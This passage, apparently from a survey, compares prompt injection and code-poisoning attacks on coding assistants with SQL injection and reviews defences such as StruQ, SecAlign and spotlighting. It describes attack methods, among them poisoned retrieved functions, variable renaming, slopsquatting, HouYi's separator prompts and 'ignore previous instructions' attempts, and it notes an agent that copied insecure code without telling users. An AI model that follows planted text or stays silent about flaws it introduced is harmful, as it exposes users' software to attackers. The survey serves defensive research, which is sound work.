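The original check keeps the user inside the log folder. The replacement only removes spaces from the ends of the file name, so a user can ask for a file elsewhere on the server. Both versions return log files correctly.

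The researchers made 85 such functions in Java and C, with comments that falsely claimed the code was safe, and added them to a collection of 12,053 harmless functions. When they asked for the 85 corresponding programs, the search program put the altered function among its top three results every time. Code Llama 13B wrote code with the chosen weakness in 79 of the 85 cases, and Qwen 3.5 9B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B each did so in 68.

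In a further run with Code Llama, harmless versions replaced the altered functions, and the weakness appeared in 25 of the 85 programs. In another, which kept the altered functions but left out the false comments, it appeared in 77. The altered functions therefore account for 52 of the additional cases and the comments for only two.

Without those comments, the planted text is only a working function with a check missing. A filter that looks for instructions would find none, as with the test files of Zhu and colleagues. A tool that looks for vulnerable code instead might catch the function.

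Gadey and colleagues also tried a defence that adds security advice to the prompt. With that advice, Code Llama still wrote the weakness in 60 cases, DeepSeek-Coder in 51 and Qwen in 34.

The experiment's design helps the attacker, because each request described the exact task that the researchers had prepared a function for. Rewording the requests made almost no difference, but with 50 unrelated requests, altered functions reached the model in only eight cases and produced vulnerable code in six. The measured success rate also depends on which judge is used. The main judge, a language model, found the weakness in 80% of Qwen's programs, and a second one found it in all of them. All three code generators were small models that run on a laptop. An attacker who poisons a public collection would also have to find out which finished products contain the planted weakness before exploiting it.

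### A new name for a variable

*XOXO* (Štorek, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes another attack, in which even the planted code has no vulnerabilities. The attacker changes only the names in existing code, which can affect what a model writes next without changing what the program does.

Štorek and colleagues demonstrated this on GitHub Copilot with a Python web application. A malicious contributor renamed a variable from USE_RAW_QUERIES to RAW_QUERIES. When another developer later asked Copilot to complete a search feature, it put the visitor's text into an SQL query without protection, which left the finished site open to ordinary SQL injection. Before the change, Copilot had written a safe version. It repeated the mistake across several sessions because its settings allowed little randomness in its output. The researchers reported the problem, and GitHub has since fixed this case.

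To find such names automatically, the researchers try many of them and measure how confident the model is in its answer. They then combine the changes that reduce its confidence most, since a less confident model is more likely to make a mistake. They tested eight models on Python tasks with separate tests for function and security. An attack counted as a success only if the model had first written correct code and, after the renaming, wrote code that still worked but failed a security test. The attack succeeded in 52% of these cases on average, including 50% for GPT-4.1 and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2.

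This success rate covers only the tasks that the model got right before any attack, so it excludes the model's own mistakes. The models passed 36% to 52% of all tasks without an attack, so a success rate of 52% means that the attack worked on roughly a fifth to a quarter of the whole set.

The rate also doesn't measure the effect of a typical renaming. An attack needed an average of 4,144 queries to GPT-4.1 and 4,690 to Claude. The experiment shows that a patient attacker can often find a harmful name if he can reproduce the context that the victim's assistant will collect. He also needs permission to change the project's code. Both conditions make the attack suit a malicious colleague better than a stranger.

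The resulting programs usually lacked a check rather than containing a suspicious line. Scanning the retrieved code for vulnerabilities would find nothing either, because the contributor's code was correct and the weakness appeared only in the model's answer.

### Whether current agents still copy bad code

The models in these poisoning studies are small or no longer current. Sun and colleagues provide newer evidence, although their experiments did not include an attacker. They studied how agents spread mistakes already in a project, and they note that an attacker who planted vulnerable code would exploit the same mechanism.

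Their second experiment used 20 tasks from five real projects in C and C++. In these languages, a program that doesn't check the size of its data can overwrite its own memory. The researchers removed code that needed such a check and asked an agent to write it again. They gave the agent the same task in two versions of each project. Similar code elsewhere in the project included the check in one version but not the other. The repository contained enough information for a secure solution in both.

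GPT-5.6 Sol wrote code that compiled and survived the test attack in 91% of attempts when the similar code was secure, and in 42% when it was insecure. The gap was at least 25 percentage points for all five agents, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and averaged 35 points. The experiment had no neutral version, so these gaps combine the harm from insecure examples with the help from secure ones. They are much larger than in the web experiment, probably because the agents had to read the surrounding code to complete this task.

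Warning the agents not to copy mistakes, or asking generally for secure code, narrowed every agent's gap, but 11 to 32 points remained. When the researchers asked GPT-6 Astra to review its own vulnerable code, it identified the mistake in 76% of cases, but it had never warned the user without being asked. In 79% of cases, it explained that it had followed similar code elsewhere in the project.

One planted weakness could therefore produce others. Once a developer accepts the new code, it becomes another example for the next agent to follow. The study tested only one step of this process, so it doesn't show how quickly weaknesses would accumulate in a real project.

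### Packages that the attacker controls

The weakness may also lie outside the code that the model writes. Most programs use packages that other people have published in a registry, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. A model that writes a program also chooses which packages it uses. If an attacker controls one of them, a single line naming that package brings the attacker's code into the finished software, and a reviewer who reads only the new program won't see that code.

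Sometimes an attacker doesn't have to influence the model, because models invent package names. Spracklen and colleagues studied 576,000 code samples generated by 16 models. According to *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), on average 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models and 21.7% of those named by open models didn't exist. *PackMonitor* (2026) gives the overall share as 19.7%, with 205,474 different invented names. According to the same paper, an attacker can collect the names that popular models invent most often and register them before anyone else does. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation with naming this attack slopsquatting.

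The model's ordinary error rate is the attacker's opportunity here, so there is no baseline to subtract. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* repeated the measurement with five leading models of 2026 and found that 3.63% to 5.02% of package mentions were invented. That is about the level of the best commercial models two years earlier. All five models invented the same 104 names, which are particularly useful to an attacker because he can register one name and reach users of every model. (Earlier versions of the paper had mistaken some names that programs use to load real packages for the names of the packages themselves. The two often differ, so counts of invented names need careful checking.)

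A developer could check whether a package exists before installing it, but this check fails as soon as someone registers the name. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half of the wrong names produced by small models running on a user's own computer already existed on PyPI as low-quality placeholders or imitations of other packages, though not all of these were necessarily malicious.

An attacker can steer the model towards his package rather than wait for it to make a mistake he can exploit. *ImportSnare* (2025) did this with poisoned documentation for Python, Rust and JavaScript. The researchers optimised the text so that a search program would rank it highly, and added suggestions in several languages that recommended the attacker's package. The attack succeeded more than half the time even against popular packages such as matplotlib, which draws charts, and needed only a small share of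 poisoned documents. Unlike the bad examples of Gadey and colleagues, these documents contain recommendations that a filter could in principle recognise. But honest documentation also recommends packages, so the filter would have to distinguish malicious recommendations from legitimate ones.

*Trust Me, Import This* (2026) describes an attack that puts the recommendation for the attacker's package in a skill that developers download for their agents. The skill must remain useful for its stated purpose, or developers would not keep it. It also makes the agent more likely to include the attacker's package in the code it writes, even when the developer's request doesn't mention a package.

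## Where the comparison with SQL injection holds and where it fails

A skill file that makes an agent choose a certain package seems to have little in common with an apostrophe typed into a login form. If the two are still the same kind of attack, developers can look for a counterpart to the parameterised query. Otherwise, a developer who relies on such a counterpart may give a model access that it shouldn't have.

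### What the attacks share

In both attacks, a program joins its owner's instructions and a stranger's text into one string and passes it to a component that acts on it. *The Essence of Command Injection Attacks in Web Applications* (Su and Wassermann, 2006) traces SQL injection to a mismatch between the web application, which handles a query as a plain run of characters, and the database, which reads the same characters as a structured command. An application that copies a complaint into a prompt makes a similar mistake if its developer assumes that the complaint can only be material for the task and can't change it.

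The component that acts on the string also has more authority than the stranger who supplied it. The site's database account can query the users table, which a visitor to the login page can't do himself, and the manager's assistant can open the firm's customer list, which the customer who wrote the complaint can't. The harm can come long after the text arrives, when an honest person makes a request that happens to use it, as with Anley's stored user name.

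Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) argue in *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* that prompt injection should be treated as a relative of older web attacks. Their survey of 105 studies compares each major risk of language-model applications with known web weaknesses on four points: how the attacker's influence enters, how the system processes it, which security boundary it crosses, and what damage follows. On this basis, they group prompt injection with SQL injection, cross-site scripting and command injection, citing a "structural similarity" between them.

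The grouping helps a security team that already reviews every place where outside text reaches a database, because it can extend the same review to prompts. But Singh and colleagues also note that a database executes input according to its syntax, while a model responds to its meaning. This difference matters more for defence than the three similarities, because the remedy for SQL injection works on syntax.

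### An attack modelled on SQL injection

The comparison has also helped researchers to design attacks. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications*, used it to build a tool called HouYi. (They are a different team from the one that built LLMSmith.)

The researchers first tried three known methods on ten commercial applications: adding a command to the input, inserting line breaks and similar characters, and telling the model to ignore what came before. They had almost no success. The two chatbots answered the test questions, as they were designed to do. When asked to print "hello world", a tool that generates web pages made a page containing the phrase, which the researchers considered weak evidence of an attack.

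One of the applications, which the researchers call DecisionAI, lists the arguments for and against a decision. When they told it to ignore its instructions and print a phrase, it rewrote the command as a decision and analysed it, treating the attack as data. Some other attempts failed because an application displayed only answers in a fixed format or timed out before the model finished.

The researchers then looked at how SQL injection solves the attacker's problem. In the login example, the apostrophe ends the value, `or 1=1` adds the new condition, and the two hyphens make the database ignore the rest of the line. HouYi's prompts also have three parts. The first looks like normal input for the application. The second, the separator, is meant to make the model treat the earlier text as finished. The third contains the attacker's request.

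To attack DecisionAI, the researchers wrote the normal question and the separator in German and the hostile request in English, so that the change of language would help mark a new task. They also asked for the answer as three advantages, because the application would not have displayed it otherwise.

HouYi finds such prompts by trial and error. It uses a language model to infer the application's purpose from sample questions and answers, generates a prompt, has a model such as GPT-3.5 judge the response, and changes the parts that didn't work. The researchers found 31 of 36 applications susceptible, and ten of the companies confirmed the findings, including the maker of the note-taking program Notion. The applications dated from 2023, and the team attacked them only as users, without planting text for them to fetch. *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025)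 reports using HouYi to test models, but with new scoring rules because the original scoring through OpenAI's models was expensive and often inaccurate.

The separator serves the same purpose as the apostrophe in SQL injection, but it has no fixed form. A programmer knows which character closes a quotation in SQL and can neutralise it. HouYi's separator may be a line break, a sentence in German or a polite request to sum up the task so far, and one that fails against one application may work against another. An attacker needs only one that works, so a defender who wanted to remove separators from incoming text would have to recognise all of them. David C warns against filtering for known phrases because an attacker can reword a request in endless ways.

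### The NCSC's argument

David C's post for the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is the best-known case against the comparison. It reports no experiments of its own. Its argument has four steps:

1. A database engine can keep commands and values apart, so parameterised queries remove the cause of SQL injection.
2. A language model makes no such distinction, because it only predicts the next token from the text so far.
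3. Prompt injection may therefore never be fully preventable in the way that SQL injection is.
4. Developers should regard the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" and limit the damage it can do.

The claim about databases is true of values, but SQL also has parts that a placeholder can't represent, and this still causes vulnerabilities. According to the public vulnerability database GCVE, a critical SQL injection flaw published in February 2026 affected the clause that sets the order of results in the open-source accounting program FacturaScripts.

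Programmers can protect such parts with a list of permitted choices, but a list isn't always enough. Su and Wassermann give the example of Bugzilla, a bug tracker that lets users save search conditions as pieces of SQL and reuse them. phpMyAdmin, a web tool for managing databases, accepts whole SQL commands. Parameters can't protect a program whose users are supposed to supply the commands. Such a program's safety depends on who can use it and what its database account is allowed to do.

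A text-to-SQL chatbot is more like phpMyAdmin, which lets users run their own queries, than a login page. Even if its model never treated data as instructions, the chatbot would still let users decide what the query does, because that is the service it offers. A login page can be cleanly protected against SQL injection because the programmer knows the whole query in advance and needs only a username and password from the visitor. Generated code is harder to secure partly because the programmer doesn't know the code in advance, and a better model wouldn't change that.

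### Does predicting tokens rule out a remedy?

The claim about language models describes their input correctly, but it doesn't establish how reliably a model can treat instructions and data differently. In the trials of older attacks that preceded HouYi, some applications treated hostile commands as data to analyse, although nothing in the structure of the input forced them to. Developers can train models to do this more consistently, but it's unclear whether training can ever give the assurance that a parser gives.

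David C's own examples show that engineers can sometimes add protections even when the lowest level of a system doesn't distinguish instructions from data. He compares SQL injection with the buffer overflow, an attack in which a program writes too much data into memory and the processor may execute part of it. A processor's memory stores both instructions and data as numbers, but engineers added protections, and he mentions a feature of ARM processors that attaches tags to memory and enforces them.

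Someone could likewise tag every token from an untrusted source. A processor has a fixed rule that blocks any operation the tag forbids, but a language model would use the tag as one more number in calculating the probabilities of the next token. The tag might make the model much less likely to follow instructions in the untrusted text without ruling it out. The argument from next-token prediction is therefore a good reason to doubt that a complete remedy will come from within current models, but it doesn't prove that a different kind of model couldn't provide one.

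The argument also leaves out that data can change the generated code without posing as an instruction, a problem that would remain even if a model could identify every instruction perfectly. The altered functions of Gadey and colleagues contained no instruction, yet they led a model to leave out a check even without their false comments. A model that treats such a function purely as data can still be influenced by it, because the developer asked the model to use it. In SQL, by contrast, a value that is treated only as data can't alter the query.

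### How much is beyond prevention?

David C thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection the way programmers can mitigate SQL injection, and he advises against using a language model where the remaining risk is unacceptable. Computer Weekly's report on his post, *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection*, went further, stating that most objective authorities see giving up language models as the only way to avoid the attack.

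The careful version concerns only whether an attacker can influence what the model writes. A developer can often prevent a particular harm without preventing that influence. In the bookshop tests of Pedro and colleagues, the read-only account stopped every attempt to change the database, however much the attacker had influenced the model's output. In the complaints example, a program without network access can't send the customer list anywhere. David C recommends safeguards like these, which apply fixed rules outside the model. They guarantee that certain actions are blocked, but not that the chart is correct.

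He also repeats a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The rule would protect the customer list, which the customer has no right to read. But the customer has no right to read other people's complaints either, so an assistant with only his privileges couldn't draw the manager's chart. The firm would have to use one component to read complaints and another to decide what to do with them.

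### The confused deputy

A confused deputy uses its own privileges for someone who lacks them. For example, a backup service might run with an administrator's rights and copy any file a user names into that user's folder. An employee who isn't allowed to open the payroll file could then name it and receive a copy. The programmer can fix this by having the service check whether the employee is allowed to read the file. This works because the service can identify who made the request.

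The vulnerable login page is a confused deputy too, since it uses the site's database account on behalf of a visitor who has no such account. So the term alone doesn't distinguish prompt injection from SQL injection. According to David C, the difference is that programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, while a language model remains open to confusion whatever they do.

In the complaints example, the model reads the manager's request and the customer's sentence, then produces one program. To apply the backup service's remedy, the assistant would have to check the lines that draw the chart against the manager's rights and the lines that send the list against the customer's. But the program doesn't record whose text led to each line, and the assistant's only information about identity is that the manager is logged in. Asking the model to label each line wouldn't help much, because the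 customer's sentence could influence the labels too.

This makes the confused deputy a better description than SQL injection for attacks that misuse access, such as the changed email address on the job site or the attempt to obtain Google's key through a crash report. It focuses on what the assistant is allowed to do, which the developer controls. It is less helpful for planted vulnerabilities. When a poisoned example leads a coding agent to omit a check on a file name, the agent is editing the project, which the developer intended it to do, so a review of its permissions would find nothing wrong.

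### A formal test for injection

Computer scientists have tried to define injection precisely enough for a program to detect it. Applying their definitions to generated code shows more exactly where the comparison with SQL injection fails.

Su and Wassermann's definition relies on the parse tree, a diagram of a command's grammar. At the top is the whole query, which branches into clauses, then into conditions, and finally into single names, numbers and symbols. Their example is a shop that looks up a customer's stored cards by the type of card. A customer who chooses type 2 produces the first of these queries, and an attacker who enters `2 OR 1=1` produces the second:

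```
SELECT cardnum FROM accounts WHERE uname='John' AND cardtype=2
SELECT cardnum FROM accounts WHERE uname='John' AND cardtype=2 OR 1=1
```

One branch of the first query's tree contains exactly what the customer entered, the number 2. No branch of the second query's tree contains exactly `2 OR 1=1`, because the 2 belongs to the comparison with cardtype and `1=1` is a separate condition. Su and Wassermann call a valid query an attack if some piece of input doesn't fill exactly one branch of a permitted kind. The programmer decides which kinds to permit, so an application like Bugzilla can accept whole conditions.

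The program SQLCheck puts invisible brackets around each input and keeps them in place while the application builds the query. It then parses the query with a grammar that allows a pair of brackets only around a permitted branch of the parse tree. In tests on five web applications, each in two programming languages, SQLCheck blocked all 36,848 attacks, allowed all 7,648 legitimate requests, and added about three milliseconds per query.

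*Defining Code-injection Attacks* (Ray and Ligatti, 2012) describes cases that this definition gets wrong. Suppose an application compares a PIN with the visitor's input, and the visitor types `exit()`, the name of a function on the database server. The input fills exactly one branch, a function call, so SQLCheck accepts it unless the programmer has forbidden function calls. SQLCheck makes the opposite error when an application joins a file name and an extension, both typed by the visitor, with a dot inside one pair of quotation marks. Neither input fills a whole branch, so SQLCheck would report an attack even though the visitor has supplied only parts of a name.

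Ray and Ligatti therefore look at what the input does in the finished program. A number or a quoted string is a finished value, because the computer has nothing left to work out. Everything else, such as an operator, a function call or a variable name, is code. They mark each character from an untrusted source as tainted, and the mark stays with the character when the application copies it. An injection occurs if at least one tainted character ends up as code. Under this definition, `exit()` is an injection and the file name is not.

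### The same test on the complaints chart

Suppose that the customer's sentence has worked, and the model has written the following program. The last line is only a sketch and would not run as it stands:

```
complaints = pandas.read_csv("complaints.csv", parse_dates=["received"])
complaints["received"].dt.to_period("M").value_counts().sort_index().plot(kind="bar")
send(file="customers.csv", to="<address from the complaint>")
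```

Only the characters of the address came from the complaint. They form a complete quoted string, which fills one branch of the parse tree, so Su and Wassermann's test finds no attack. The string is also a finished value, so Ray and Ligatti's test finds none either. The command to send the file is code, but the model wrote that Python after the customer asked in English for a copy of the list.

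Both definitions assume that hostile input reaches the finished program as traceable characters. Su and Wassermann look for the input, perhaps after filtering, as part of the query, while Ray and Ligatti track characters copied from the input. The customer's text influences the code the model writes, but that influence can't be traced through characters in the code.

The same tests can raise false alarms on generated code. If the file of complaints had come from an outside supplier, its column headings would be untrusted text. Python allows a programmer to write `complaints.received` instead of `complaints["received"]`, which makes the heading a name in the program instead of a quoted string. Ray and Ligatti's test would then report an injection, even though the chart is harmless.

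They also describe a broader kind of taint that passes to anything an application calculates from a tainted character. For example, if an application converts the input `exit` to uppercase and uses the result as a command, the command is tainted even though none of its characters were copied from the input. But a language model calculates every token from the whole context, so once the context includes a complaint, this rule taints the entire program, including the lines that draw the chart. The rule therefore flags harmless programs as well as malicious ones, while tracking only copied characters misses the attack.

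### Changing the stranger's text and comparing the code

Another approach compares results and ignores the path from the input to the code. It goes back to *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982), in which Goguen and Meseguer wanted a simple way to state what a secure computer system must prevent. When several groups of users give commands to one machine, group A does not interfere with group B if B always sees the same output as it would if all of A's commands were deleted. This property is called noninterference. According to SRI, the research institute where they developed it, noninterference provided a formal basis for military systems that handle several levels of secrecy.

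For a code-generating pipeline, let T be everything trustworthy in the context, such as the developer's instructions and the manager's request. Let U be the untrusted text, and U′ any other text in its place. Noninterference then requires that

```
program(T, U) = program(T, U′)   for every U and U′
```

Under this test, the model must write the same program no matter what the strangers wrote. Ray and Ligatti propose a similar test, which they call code interference, for ordinary applications. It compares only the parts of the program that count as code and allows the values to differ.

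This test suits the complaints chart. The right program depends on the column names and the firm's date format, and shouldn't depend on what any customer complained about. If one complaint leads to a program that sends the customer list and another doesn't, the complaints have interfered, even though no tainted character became code. The test works for any language or wording and doesn't require anyone to recognise an instruction.

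For the chart, it is safer to compare the whole program, including its values. Suppose the manager had also asked the assistant to email her the chart. A hostile complaint might replace her address with the attacker's and change nothing else. An address is a finished value, so under Ray and Ligatti's version this would not count as interference.

Applying the test to a real model raises two difficulties. Models usually choose tokens with some randomness, so two runs on the same context can produce different programs. The requirement then has to be that each possible program is equally likely with either text:

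```
P(program | T, U) = P(program | T, U′)   for every U and U′
```

The other difficulty is that noninterference has to hold for every possible complaint. A tester can generate the program with real complaints and again with invented ones, then look for suspicious differences. This may expose an attack, but even if a thousand pairs of programs match, a sentence that nobody has tried could still change the program. To guarantee noninterference, a developer has to keep the complaints away from the model until it has written the program. This guarantee comes from the system's design and doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

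### When the code should depend on the stranger

Ray and Ligatti found their code-interference test too strict even for some ordinary applications. In their example, a bank customer chooses the currency for displaying his balance. If he picks a foreign one, the application adds a multiplication by the exchange rate to its query, so his input changes the code, but only in the way the programmer planned.

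With coding agents, such changes are often the purpose of the task. Suppose a stranger reports that a booking program crashes on 29 February, and a developer asks an agent to read the report and fix the bug. If the report described a crash on the payment page instead, the agent should write a different patch. An agent that wrote the same patch for every report would satisfy noninterference, but it couldn't fix the range of bugs that people report.

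The table applies three tests to six cases: Su and Wassermann's, Ray and Ligatti's, and code interference.

| Case | Input escapes its branch | Copied text becomes code | Code depends on the input | Is it an attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A visitor logs in as doe | No | No | No | No |
| A visitor enters `' or 1=1 --` as the name | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A visitor enters `exit()` as the PIN | No, unless function calls are forbidden | Yes | Yes | Yes |
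| A customer chooses a foreign currency | No | No | Yes | No |
| A complaint makes the chart program send the customer list | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| A bug report leads an agent to write the right patch | No | No | Yes | No |

The stolen list and the correct patch give the same results in all three tests, so knowing that the stranger's text influenced the code is no longer enough to identify an attack. Somebody also has to decide which influence is acceptable.

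Part of that decision can be written as a rule. Goguen and Meseguer's definition can be limited to particular commands, so that one group may affect another in some ways but not others. A developer could similarly let a bug report influence the code that handles dates, but not the list of packages, the build scripts or the addresses the program contacts. A program outside the agent could enforce much of this by rejecting any patch that changes the wrong files.

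The rule doesn't help with a harmful change in the right file. Suppose the report blames the crash on a check that rejects valid dates, and suggests removing the check. The writer may have found the true cause, or may know that the check also blocks an attack they are planning. The report and the agent's patch could be identical in both cases. To tell the cases apart, someone has to find out what the check does and whether the report is accurate. A human maintainer would have to do the same.

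The comparison with SQL injection fails most clearly when a developer wants untrusted text to affect the code. The designer of a login page can prevent visitors from ever changing the structure of the query without losing anything. But a developer who gives a stranger's bug report to an agent wants the report to affect the code, and needs a way to judge whether the effect is good, which even a perfect separation of instructions from data doesn't provide.

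### A remedy that many programmers didn't use

David C writes that SQL injection became known in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them. He says a decade of break-ins led to better default settings and methods, and the attack is "now rarely seen in websites". He fears that prompt injection will cause a similar wave of breaches if developers build language models into most applications before they take the risk seriously.

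In March 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint alert urging software makers to eliminate SQL injection (CISA, 2024). They complained that manufacturers were still shipping products with the flaw two decades after the problem and effective remedies had become widely known. The agencies recommended parameterised queries, the same kind of protection that a 1998 *Phrack* article had preferred. An editor's note in *Secure by Design Alert* (2024), published by the security training organisation SANS, called SQL injection the "least necessary" vulnerability because it is so easy to prevent and find.

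The alert followed attacks in 2023, claimed by the criminal group Cl0p, on a file-transfer product made by Progress. Security Boulevard's *CISA, FBI Push Software Developers to Eliminate SQL Injection Flaws* (2024) cites an estimate by the security company Emsisoft that the attacks affected 2,769 organisations and almost 95 million people. One unprotected query in a widely used product can do more damage than the same mistake on thousands of small web sites.

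The rankings give a similar impression. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses*, based on 39,080 published vulnerabilities, ranks SQL injection second, up from third the year before and behind cross-site scripting. GCVE's database links 28,615 vulnerabilities from all years to SQL injection. Buro and Mastroeni's *Abstract Code Injection* reports that OWASP rated injection attacks in general as the most critical risk to web applications for almost a decade. OWASP's separate list for applications built on language models now ranks prompt injection first.

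These figures don't directly contradict David C, because he writes about web sites and MITRE's list concerns published vulnerabilities, which are mostly in products that many customers install. A flaw in a company's own web site usually gets no entry. MITRE also notes that only four of the SQL injection flaws behind its 2025 ranking appear in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited. SQL injection may well have become rare on well-maintained sites while remaining common in business software. But David C gives no figures for web sites, and the rankings are good evidence against any broader claim that the problem is over.

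Parameterised queries spread slowly partly because they are optional. Every common programming language still lets a programmer join strings into a query, and the result works normally until somebody attacks it. Better defaults helped because programmers no longer had to remember the danger each time they wrote a query.

Securing a code-generating pipeline involves a harder trade-off than preventing SQL injection. Switching to parameterised queries removes no features from the login page, and a user named O'Reilly can still log in. But hiding complaints from the model, cutting off a program's network access or stopping an agent from changing the build scripts also prevents some legitimate uses. If many companies put off a remedy with almost no drawbacks, they will probably be even slower to adopt restrictions that their customers notice.

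## Training a model to tell instructions from data

Training a model to ignore instructions in untrusted text would avoid the trade-off between security and useful features. The manager's assistant could read every complaint, keep all its access, and still write only the program she asked for.

### Separate inputs for instructions and data

In 2022, Willison wished for a model that accepts instructions and data as separate parameters. Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024), in *StruQ*, built a system with such an interface and modelled it on the parameterised query.

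A program called the front end receives the developer's instruction and the data separately, then joins them into one text, separated by delimiters. Ordinary delimiters are easy to fake. The visitor to the job site did so by typing the chatbot's labels. StruQ instead uses reserved tokens, which are extra entries in the model's vocabulary that have no other use.

The front end also has to stop a stranger from typing the characters that stand for a reserved token. It deletes every such string from the data and searches again until it finds none, because a deletion can create a new match. (Deleting "cat" from "cacatt" leaves "cat".)

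The researchers then fine-tuned the model, continuing its training on examples chosen for this purpose. About half the examples were ordinary. In about a quarter, the data ended with an extra instruction borrowed from another example. In the rest, the data contained a false answer followed by a new instruction, set off by invented delimiters, much like the fake record that defeated the job-site chatbot's rules. The correct output was always the answer to the developer's instruction, so the model learned to ignore instructions in the data.

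StruQ tested its training on two small models, Llama 7B and Mistral 7B, using attacks meant to make them print a particular word. The best handwritten attack worked on 96% of tasks before the training, and none exceeded 2% afterwards. The models' ordinary answers were about as good as before. Automated attacks succeeded more often after the training. When another language model kept rewriting the attack in response to the target's answers, the training cut the success rate from 97% to 9% on Llama, but only from 100% to 36% on Mistral. A method that uses the model's own parameters to search for an effective string still succeeded in 58% of cases on Llama and 56% on Mistral.

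StruQ therefore provides half of the protection of a parameterised query. The filter guarantees that the data contains no reserved tokens. But the model has only learned from examples to ignore instructions after a certain token, and well-chosen text can still make it follow them.

### Showing the model the wrong answer

StruQ trains the model only on the right answer to an attacked example. A model can produce a huge number of texts, so raising the probability of one good answer may do little to lower the probability of a particular bad one. In *SecAlign*, Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) trained models on both the right and the wrong answers.

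In one training example, the instruction asks for a Python function, the data says the function should check whether a number is prime, and an attacker has added a question about whether dinosaurs exist. The good answer is the function, and the bad answer responds to the attacker's question by saying that dinosaurs are extinct. A short program can assemble such examples from an existing training collection, so nobody has to write attacks by hand.

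The training method, direct preference optimization, compares the two answers:

```
margin = log( P(good) / P0(good) ) − log( P(bad) / P0(bad) )
loss   = −log( 1 / (1 + e^(−0.1 × margin)) )
```

P is the probability that the model now gives a particular answer, and P0 is the probability that it gave that answer before this training. Each training step adjusts the model to reduce the loss, which falls as the good answer becomes more likely relative to the bad one. Comparing P with P0 limits how far the model drifts from its earlier behaviour.

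The tests used instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Without a defence, the strongest attack succeeded in 89% of cases against Mistral and 97% against Llama. StruQ reduced these rates to 27% and 45%, and SecAlign reduced them to 1% and 8%. SecAlign resisted attacks much more sophisticated than those in its training examples, which suggested that it might also work against previously unknown attacks.

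*May I have your Attention?* (Pandya, Labunets and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack designed around the internal structure of models trained with StruQ and SecAlign, which succeeded up to 70% of the time. The attack requires a copy of the model's parameters, which anyone can download for an open model but not for one that a company keeps on its own servers.

### Several levels of trust

StruQ and SecAlign sort text into only two kinds, instructions and data. A commercial assistant may receive text from the company that built it, from the user and from tools. OpenAI's *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) proposes ranking these sources and training the model to follow the higher-ranking one when their instructions conflict. It compares earlier models to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges, and cites SQL injection as a problem that programmers solved by not treating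 users' input as privileged.

Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini, which reportedly had this training, and found that one simple attack worked 1% of the time. They could not run their attacks that need a model's parameters, because OpenAI doesn't release them. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extended the ranking to five levels.

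A trained hierarchy depends on the surrounding software to label each text correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that once a text carries a privileged label, the training gives that text more influence. Cline's issue job made this kind of mistake when it copied the title of a stranger's issue into the same prompt as the maintainers' instructions. Even a model that obeyed the hierarchy perfectly would have had no label marking the title as less trusted.

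The training also assumes that the model should never follow an instruction in untrusted text. *SecPO* (2026), which describes a newer training method, states this assumption explicitly. Its definition of prompt injection excludes cases where the model has to decide for itself what to trust, and cases where it should follow an instruction in the data because doing so serves the user's request. Coding agents routinely face both. A developer who asks an agent to get an unfamiliar project running wants it to follow the README, and a model that had fully learned to ignore instructions in such files couldn't do the job.

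### Marking every word

A developer who can't retrain a model can still make untrusted text look different from the rest of the prompt. Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft tested three ways of doing this in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024). Delimiting puts symbols before and after the text. Datamarking also puts a symbol between the words, so that a complaint might read "the^parcel^arrived^late". Encoding converts the text into a standard code such as base64, which capable models can read. In each case, the developer explains the marking in the prompt and tells the model not to obey any marked text.

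The team used 1,000 documents containing simple attacks that told the model to answer with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised them, delimiters cut the attacks' success rate by about half, datamarking reduced it from about 50% to 3.1%, and encoding reduced it to zero. But GPT-3.5 made many more mistakes in its ordinary work when the text was encoded, while GPT-4 handled encoded text well. The researchers advise against delimiters because an attacker who learns them can add them to the text, and recommend changing the datamarking symbols at random for each request.

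They also warn that datamarking may not suit source code. In Python, for example, the spaces at the start of a line affect what the program does, so replacing them may confuse a coding agent.

Google tried inserting a marker into incoming emails every eight characters. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), this worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the attacker's trigger phrases. If so, the markers made the attack harder for the model to read rather than teaching it that the email was data, and an attacker may be able to find wording that still works.

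Hines and colleagues compare spotlighting to an old telephone system that sent control signals over the same line as the voices but at a different pitch. The different pitch kept voices from triggering the controls by accident, but callers who could produce the right tone could still make free calls. Telephone companies eventually moved the signals to a separate channel. The researchers see no straightforward way to give current language models a separate channel for instructions.

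### Attackers who adapt

Most of the success rates so far come from attacks that researchers had prepared before they met the defence. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that such tests say little about a real attacker, who can study a defence and try again. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences:

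- Three add text to the prompt: spotlighting, repeating the user's request after the untrusted text, and a prompt optimised to resist attacks.
- Three change the model through training: StruQ, Meta SecAlign (a larger successor to SecAlign) and Circuit Breakers.
- Four are detectors, separate programs that look for signs of an attack: Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor.
- Two, Data Sentinel and MELON, run a hidden test that the attacker isn't supposed to know about.

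Circuit Breakers and the optimised prompt mainly address jailbreaks, in which users try to obtain forbidden content themselves. The other ten address prompt injection.

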